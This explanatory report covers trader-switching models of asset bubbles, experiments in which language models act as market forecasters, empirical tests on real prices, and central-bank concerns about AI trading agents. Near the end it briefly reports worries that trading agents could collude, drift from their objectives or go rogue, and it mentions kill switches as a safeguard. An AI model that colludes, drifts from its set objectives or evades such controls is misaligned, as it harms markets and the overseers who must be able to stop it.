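Two experiments with Qwen3-14B come closer to showing what causes bubbles than the comparison of 15 models, which cannot establish causes. The model produced a bubble in all 20 runs with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. When the researchers left reasoning off but encouraged the model to look for accelerating trends, bubbles formed in 52% of 40 runs. Reasoning therefore made this model's market less stable, even though the strongest models in the comparison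 kept the price near 60.

The strongest models may also have had prior information about the experiment. When Saxena and colleagues showed the models the experiment's instructions, o3, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash identified the original paper. Gemini-2.5-Flash did not identify it but described its main finding. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred in its explanations to the price formula, which the instructions do not contain. None of the models could report how high the human bubbles had risen.

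The researchers argue that memory of the experiment does not drive their main results, because no model copied the human price paths. The argument is persuasive for Qwen3-14B, which they consider most like people and which showed no sign of knowing the experiment, but less so for the three models that held the price near 60, which all showed some knowledge of it. The fundamental value is easy to calculate (3/0.05 = 60), but a model that knows the experiment is about deviations from that value could be more likely to rely on it. A version with an unfamiliar story and different numbers would be a better test.

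There were also only six runs for each of the OpenAI models and for the two Gemini models. AI companies have since released much stronger models, and the pattern across the 15 tested models does not guarantee that newer ones will keep prices near fundamental value.

### Mixed markets

Each market of identical models behaved the same way in every run, except the Qwen3-32B market. Saxena and colleagues then put six different models into one market: two that had always formed bubbles (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two that had formed none but made biased forecasts (R1-Llama and Gemma), and two that had stayed near 60 (GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash).

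This market produced a bubble in 26 of 50 runs, although the runs differed only in the random choices the models made. In 15 of those 26 runs, the price was volatile mainly in the first half, and in 5 it was volatile throughout. In the other 6, the first half was fairly calm and a bubble formed later. More than half of the 24 runs without a bubble stayed calm throughout. As in Anufriev and Hommes's model, small early differences may have decided which way of forecasting came to dominate.

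Bubbles still formed when the researchers made the models' replies less random, so the result does not depend on very random replies. They formed in 55% of runs at the lowest randomness setting and 41% at the middle one, though the samples were small (20 and 17 runs, respectively).

Two bubble-forming models in a group of six could not have produced the highest prices alone. If GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had kept forecasting the fundamental value of 60, the price could not have risen above about 655, even if the other four had forecast the maximum of 1,000. Prices went well above 655, so at least one of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash must have stopped forecasting 60.

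This was the only mixture that gave such varied results. Markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B and one other model always formed bubbles. Mixing models can therefore make the outcome unpredictable, but the experiment does not show how often this happens.

### One forecaster among five trend followers

The markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B show how a model that normally forecasts 60 responds to trend followers. If the five copies forecast 300 and the sixth model forecasts 60, the price is about 250, so the sixth model misses by far more than 7 and earns nothing. If it also forecasts 300, the price rises to about 289. Following the others makes its forecast more accurate but pushes the price further from fundamental value.

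GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash started by forecasting 60 and then switched to trend following. According to the explanations they gave, GPT-5 Mini first combined fundamental value with the trend and later relied on the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to predict what the other forecasters would do. Saxena and colleagues compare this to how forecasters in switching models choose rules based on past performance.

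Gemini-3-Flash earned an average of 535.5 points per period, compared with 387.9 for the copies of Qwen3-14B in its market. GPT-5 Mini earned 320.1, while the trend followers in its market averaged 405.8. Adapting to a bubble is therefore not always enough to beat the traders who create it. Both models earned far less than the maximum of 1,300, so neither had learned to predict the other traders accurately.

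GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had opposite effects on the price. In a market of six Qwen3-14B copies, a bubble took 6.6 periods to peak and 8.6 to lose half its height. With GPT-5 Mini as the sixth forecaster, both figures rose to 9.2, which the researchers describe as dampening volatility. With Gemini-3-Flash, they fell to 6.1 and 5.9, which the researchers describe as worsening volatility.

The evidence that Gemini-3-Flash destabilized the market is weaker than this description suggests. Bubbles rose only slightly faster with it in the market, and the clearest change was that they burst sooner. A faster fall makes prices more volatile, but it also shortens the time the share is badly overpriced. Even so, Gemini-3-Flash did not calm the market, although it earned more than the other model and had kept the price at exactly 60 when it was the only model trading.

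### Switching trading styles on instruction

Researchers can also study switching by telling language models what should influence them. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) had 32 agents trade five real stocks at their 2024 prices. Every ten trading days, the agents could switch between a fundamental style and a technical one, which relied on price and volume patterns. The researchers gave the agents different combinations of four traits: reluctance to change style after losses, a tendency to follow the majority, sensitivity to the other style's profits, and sensitivity to mispricing.

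For each trait, the researchers tested whether the 16 agents with it showed more of the expected behaviour than the 16 without it. They repeated this test with four language models. Loss aversion had the expected effect in all four, the tendency to follow the majority only in Qwen, and sensitivity to the other style's profits only in GPT-4o-mini. Sensitivity to mispricing did not have the expected effect in any of them. A simple rule-based model showed all four effects.

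The isolated results for Qwen and GPT-4o-mini may be due to chance. Each had a p-value of 0.04, and the researchers ran twelve tests on these three traits, so one or two such results would not be surprising even if the traits had no effect.

Sensitivity to the other style's profits is the trait closest to the switching rule in Brock and Hommes's models, but three of the four language models did not show it reliably. This does not necessarily conflict with the behaviour of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash. A forecaster who sticks to 60 during a bubble can lose all its earnings in a period, while the difference in profits between two trading styles over ten days may be small and hard to distinguish from luck. Li and colleagues also used recorded prices, so an agent could not change either style's profits by switching.

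## Evidence from real stock and currency prices

There is no public record of which traders are following the trend and which are betting on fundamental value. To find out whether real traders switch between these strategies, researchers must infer it from prices or ask people what they expect. Models with switching fit stock and currency prices fairly well, but the evidence that past profit drives the switching is much weaker.

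### What real prices have in common

*Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001) collects the regularities, or stylised facts, that appear in the prices of many assets. The table gives their typical sizes for daily data.

| Stylised fact | Typical size |
| --- | --- |
| Returns are hard to predict from past returns | Correlation between one day's return and the next is close to zero |
| Extreme moves are frequent | Tail exponent of about 3, mostly between 2 and 5 |
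| Volatility comes in clusters | Correlation between the sizes of successive moves is about 0.2 and fades over months |
| Large falls are more common than equally large rises | Clear in stock indices, much weaker in currencies |

With a tail exponent of 3, doubling the size of a move divides its frequency by 2³ = 8. If a price moves by more than 3% on one day in 100, it moves by more than 6% on one day in 800, or about once every three years. If daily returns followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, a move of more than 5% would happen about once in 7,000 years. US share prices fell by more than 20% in one day in October 1987.

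Lux and Marchesi (1999) showed in *Scaling and criticality in a stochastic multi-agent model of a financial market* that trading alone can make large price changes cluster and some of them extreme. These patterns therefore don't require news that is itself clustered and sometimes dramatic, though that is the simplest explanation.

### Optimists, pessimists and fundamentalists

In Lux and Marchesi's simulation, news changes the fundamental value in small, normally distributed steps that do not cluster. Besides fundamentalists, the model has trend followers, who buy while optimistic and sell while pessimistic.

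Traders change modes at random moments, but some changes are more likely than others. A pessimist tends to become an optimist when most trend followers are optimistic or the price has been rising. Trend followers also compare their own returns with what a fundamentalist could expect to earn when the price returns to fundamental value. They discount the fundamentalist's gain because it is uncertain and lies in the future.

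When the price equals fundamental value and optimists balance pessimists, no mode earns more than another. Nothing then holds the share of trend followers in place, so it drifts at random until it passes a threshold above which small disturbances grow. A stripped-down version shows why volatility rises so steeply near this threshold. Let z be the share of trend followers, and suppose that

price change = 1.5·z·(last price change) − 0.1·(1 − z)·(price − value) + random shock

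Disturbances die out if 1.5·z is below 1, so the threshold is z = 2/3.

| Share of trend followers | Volatility, as a multiple of the shocks |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.1 |
| 40% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 2.3 |
| 65% | 4.5 |

Volatility hardly changes when the share of trend followers rises from 20% to 40%, but it nearly doubles when the share rises from 60% to 65%. Once the share is above the threshold, price swings grow until the price is so far from fundamental value that fundamentalism looks more profitable than trend following. Traders then switch back, and the market calms down. This version of the model also makes successive returns strongly correlated, which Lux and Marchesi's full model largely avoids.

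The simulated prices had fat tails and long-lasting volatility clusters, like real market prices. However, Egenter, Lux and Stauffer (1999) found in *Finite-size effects in Monte Carlo simulations of two stock market models* that the realistic fluctuations fade as the number of traders becomes very large. Traders switch at random, and in a large crowd their switches average out. As with the minority game, it is therefore unclear whether the mechanism would work in a market with millions of participants, unless many of them act together.

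### Two groups in US stock prices

Boswijk, Hommes and Manzan (2007), in *Behavioral heterogeneity in stock prices*, estimated a version of Brock and Hommes's model on yearly US data from 1871 to 2003. They assumed that the ratio of price to dividend has a constant fundamental level. If x is the deviation of the actual ratio from that level and n is the share of fundamentalists, their estimate is

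R·x(t) = n·0.762·x(t−1) + (1 − n)·1.135·x(t−1) + shock

Fundamentalists expect the deviation to shrink by about a quarter in a year, and trend followers expect it to grow by 13.5%. If R is 1.05, a deviation of 10 shrinks to 7.3 when everyone is a fundamentalist and grows to 10.8 when everyone follows the trend. With that R, the deviation grows only if trend followers make up more than about 77% of the market. The results were similar with earnings in place of dividends.

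A statistical test rejected a model in which all traders follow one fixed rule in favour of a model with two groups of traders whose relative sizes change. According to the estimates, trend followers dominated only occasionally before the 1990s but then dominated for several years in a row, which would explain why share prices rose so far above their fundamental level in the late 1990s.

The intensity of choice β is estimated much less precisely than the two forecasting rules. Its estimate was 10.29 with a standard error of 6.94, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 24 and includes zero, the value at which traders ignore profits. Boswijk and colleagues point out that such imprecision is common in models of this kind, because large changes in β may hardly affect the shares of traders using each rule. They consider it more important that the two rules clearly differ. That difference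 is reasonable support for the existence of two groups, but it does not show that profit moves traders between them.

The fundamental level is also hard to establish. If investors in the 1990s reasonably demanded a lower return on shares than earlier generations had, the correct ratio was higher than the historical one, and part of the "bubble" was a change in fundamental value. Hommes and in 't Veld (2017) addressed this problem in *Booms, busts and behavioural heterogeneity in stock prices*, using quarterly data and a second benchmark in which investors' required return varies. They still found two groups of investors, but both benchmarks rest on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from prices alone.

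### A contest between switching rules

*Structural stochastic volatility in asset pricing dynamics* (Franke and Westerhoff, 2012) compares how well several rules for how traders switch strategies explain daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In some versions, traders favoured the strategy that had earned more. In others, they copied the majority or became fundamentalists when the price was far from fundamental value.

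The researchers summarised the real data in nine numbers, including the average size of a daily move, the tail exponent and the correlation between the sizes of moves up to 100 days apart. They searched for the parameters that made each model's simulated numbers as close as possible to the real ones. They also counted how often all nine numbers from a simulation fell within the range that sampling error allows.

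In the winning version, traders do not look at past profits at all. With prices in logarithms and n again the share of fundamentalists, the appeal of fundamentalism is

appeal = 1.79·(n − share of trend followers) − 0.327 + 18.43·(price − value)²

The first term is herding, the second is a slight general preference for trend following, and the third is the effect of mispricing. The softmax rule turns this appeal into the share of traders using each strategy the next day. Doubling β and halving all three coefficients would leave the traders' behaviour unchanged, so the data cannot determine β separately, and Franke and Westerhoff set it to 1.

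In the other estimates, trend following drives the price much less than it does in Brock and Hommes's bubbles. Even if everyone followed the trend, a 1% rise in the price would lead them to push it up by only another 0.015%. Trend followers stand out because their orders are more erratic than those of fundamentalists. Their random trading alone would move the price by about 2.1% on a typical day, compared with 0.8% for fundamentalists. Volatility is therefore high whenever most traders are trend followers, even if no trend is under way.

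When the price is at fundamental value, these equations settle at about 20% fundamentalists and a daily volatility of 1.7%. When the log price is 0.2 away from fundamental value (about 22% too high or 18% too low), they settle at about 83% fundamentalists and a daily volatility of 0.7%. Volatility is therefore lowest when the price is furthest from fundamental value, so the model explains volatility clusters well but explains poorly how bubbles burst. The model is also symmetric between rises and falls, so it cannot explain why large falls are more common than large rises in stock indices.

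Evidence from currencies suggests that mispricing has the opposite effect. Westerhoff and Reitz (2003), in *Nonlinearities and cyclical behavior*, estimated that fundamentalists leave the market as an exchange rate moves further from its fundamental value, perhaps because they lose faith in their method. Mispricing would then make the market less stable. It is hard to tell whether the results differ because stock and currency traders behave differently or because the two models make different assumptions.

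### Other explanations of the same facts

The main objection to this evidence is that very different mechanisms produce the same stylised facts. Patzelt and Pawelzik matched the Dow Jones index with traders who never learn, where the only change is that wealth moves between them. Kirman's *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (1993) describes agents who hold one of two opinions, meet at random and sometimes adopt each other's opinion. If they rarely change their minds on their own, most of them hold the same opinion for long periods before the majority shifts to the other. Traders who behave like this can cause volatility clusters without comparing profits.

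Debt can have a similar effect. In *Leverage causes fat tails and clustered volatility*, Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2012) simulated funds that borrow to buy underpriced shares. When the price falls, lenders demand repayment, so these fundamentalists have to sell shares that have just become cheaper, as trend followers would.

Researchers can observe such forced trading in real markets. For example, an exchange-traded fund that promises twice the daily return of an index needs an exposure of 200 for every 100 of investors' money. If the index falls by 10%, the fund loses 20, leaving 80 of investors' money and an exposure of 180. It must then sell 20 to bring its exposure back to twice its capital. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent volatility in South Korean share prices as evidence that this kind of selling can amplify falls. The fund follows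 a fixed rule that ignores past profits, but an outsider who saw only prices might conclude that trend followers had come to dominate the market.

Switching models are also flexible enough to fit many patterns. In *Adaptive agent-based modeling in finance*, Esposito (2025) notes that there is no standard model and that even the simplest ones have many parameters, most of which nobody can observe directly. Researchers must decide, for instance, whether an auctioneer or a market maker sets the price, and whether traders compare strategies explicitly or pick them up from one another. Each choice can change how the simulated market behaves.

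β is especially hard to estimate. Suppose that two modes' scores differ by only 0.01. The better mode then attracts 50.2% of traders if β is 1 and 52.5% if β is 10, a difference that random price movements would easily hide. If the scores differ by 5, it attracts over 99% in both cases. Prices are informative about β only when the differences in score are neither very small nor very large, and researchers have to calculate those scores from assumed strategies in the first place.

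In *Estimation of financial agent-based models with simulated maximum likelihood*, Kukacka and Barunik (2017) also had difficulty estimating β in Brock and Hommes's model. They first checked on artificial data that their method could recover the model's parameters, then applied it to real stock markets. They found evidence that traders use different forecasting rules, with slightly more fundamentalists than trend followers, but their estimate of β was not statistically significant. Market stability in the model depends heavily on β, so these estimates cannot show that real markets are in the unstable range.

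### Surveys and forecasting tests

Frankel and Froot (1990), in *Chartists, Fundamentalists, and Trading in the Foreign Exchange Market*, looked at forecasts directly, using a magazine's regular review of firms that sold currency forecasts. In 1978 most of the firms relied on economic fundamentals, but by the late 1980s firms that relied on past price patterns outnumbered them by more than two to one. In between, the dollar had risen for years in a way that fundamentals could not easily explain, so trend followers probably had the better record. This is about as close as real data come to showing the switch that the models assume, though it covers only a few dozen firms and a single episode.

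Stock investors extrapolate as well. Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, compared several surveys and found that investors expect high returns after prices have risen, although later returns tend to be low at those times. In laboratory experiments where higher forecasts raise the price, forecasters also follow trends.

A more recent survey offers less support for switching. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) matched wealthy US investors' survey answers with their portfolios. Optimists held more shares, but the effect was small on average, and a change in an investor's beliefs did not predict when they would trade. Most of the variation in beliefs came from lasting differences between people. The survey covered private investors, however, and professional traders may well change their views faster.

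Researchers can also test the models on data they did not use to fit them. Ghonghadze and Lux (2016), in *Bringing an elementary agent-based model to the data*, used a herding model to forecast the volatility of stocks, currencies and gold. They compared it with GARCH, a standard statistical model that predicts volatility from recent volatility and does not model traders. The herding model's forecasts were nearly as accurate as GARCH's overall and often contained useful information that GARCH's lacked.

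*Direct comparison of agent-based models of herding in financial markets* (Barde, 2016) compared three such models on 24 stock indices and exchange rates. Franke and Westerhoff's model did best, but it generally explained the data about as well as a GARCH-family model, so its fit to prices is little evidence that its account of the traders is correct.

Better calibration can at least show how uncertain the estimates are. Bayesian methods produce a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one. Some newer methods train a neural network on many simulated markets to estimate which parameters are likely to have produced a given price series. If two mechanisms generate the same prices, though, no method can distinguish them using prices alone. Records of individual traders' orders would help more, because they could show whether a trader who has just lost money on one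 strategy switches to another.

### Efficient and adaptive markets

The usual alternative to these models is the efficient market hypothesis, according to which prices reflect all available information and change only when there is news. It explains why returns are so hard to predict. It is also difficult to refute, because any test needs an assumption about the return investors should expect for bearing risk. If shares return more than expected after a crash, the price may have been too low, or investors may have demanded a higher return for holding shares when risk was high.

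The hypothesis explains the size of price movements less well. In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1989) found it difficult to attribute more than a third of the variation in US stock returns to economic news. They could identify no major news on many of the days with the largest moves. Esposito adds that if prices reflected every piece of news immediately, investors would trade far less than they do.

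Andrew Lo proposed a compromise in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004). He regards groups of market participants, such as pension funds, market makers and hedge funds, as "species" that compete for profits and survive by adapting. A market should be very efficient when many of them compete for scarce profits, as in US government bonds, and less efficient when few compete for plentiful profits, as in Renaissance paintings. Efficiency can therefore rise and fall over time. Lo found that the correlation between successive monthly US stock returns varied over the decades, and that by this measure the market was more efficient in parts of the 1950s than in the early 1990s.

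McLean and Pontiff (2016) provide stronger evidence of adaptation in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* They studied 97 characteristics that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. The returns from trading on these characteristics were 26% lower after the original data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop is a rough estimate of how much of the original result was luck. Much of the rest probably came from investors who read the papers and traded on them, much as speculators in the minority game eliminate a pattern by trading on it.

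Adaptation in this sense means that profitable patterns attract money and then shrink. Believers in efficient markets would expect this too, and it doesn't imply that prices cycle or become chaotic. Lo's hypothesis can also fit almost any history of rising and falling efficiency, unless it predicts when each should happen. The switching models make more precise claims, so researchers can find fault with their estimates.

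### AI traders who respond alike

Regulators have begun to ask how prices would behave if AI agents did much of the trading. In the speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in times of stress, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones.

Funds' orders cancel out less when the funds trade alike. Suppose 100 funds each place orders with a standard deviation of 1. If the orders are independent, they largely cancel out, and the average order has a standard deviation of 0.10. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two funds raises this to 0.33, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 0.71. Adding more funds barely helps, because at a correlation of 0.1 the figure never falls below about 0.32. Lux and Marchesi's mechanism may weaken in a large market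 because traders' random switches average out, but this averaging largely disappears if many traders run on the same AI model.

The risk from agents being similar also depends on what they have in common. Agents that all sell after a fall deepen it, while agents that all buy when the price is below a sound estimate of fundamental value steady the market, as some language models did in the forecasting experiments.

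In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, made a similar point about agents that work as intended. In the Bank of England record of its meeting, the committee notes that if agents respond in the same way to information or incentives, deposits and investments could shift faster, leaving firms and authorities less time to react. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, also sees a risk of collusion between trading agents and a threat to the supply of liquidity. The concern about collusion has some basis, because simulated sellers and speculators have learned to keep profits high without communicating, but this evidence comes from simple artificial markets.

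For now, few such agents seem to be trading on their own. The committee judged that their use in functions critical to the financial system still appeared limited. In an October survey of UK financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, some 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The survey covers all financial services, so the figures for trading may differ. Breeden's impression in June was that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

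In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders think autonomous agents are far from replacing them, citing the danger of agents going rogue and the value of human relationships. Their view deserves some weight because they know the work, but they have an obvious interest in believing it. Models could also affect prices without replacing traders, since people who ask similar models for advice may place similar orders.

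The Bank is studying the problem with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. In their Project Logos, AI agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and the researchers look for design features that lead to herding. Breeden suggests this work could also test safeguards, such as including public policy goals in the agents' objectives or a kill switch that limits or stops trading across the market. A kill switch would interrupt a wave of selling, but unless the firms changed their agents in the meantime, the same agents would still be set to sell when trading resumed.
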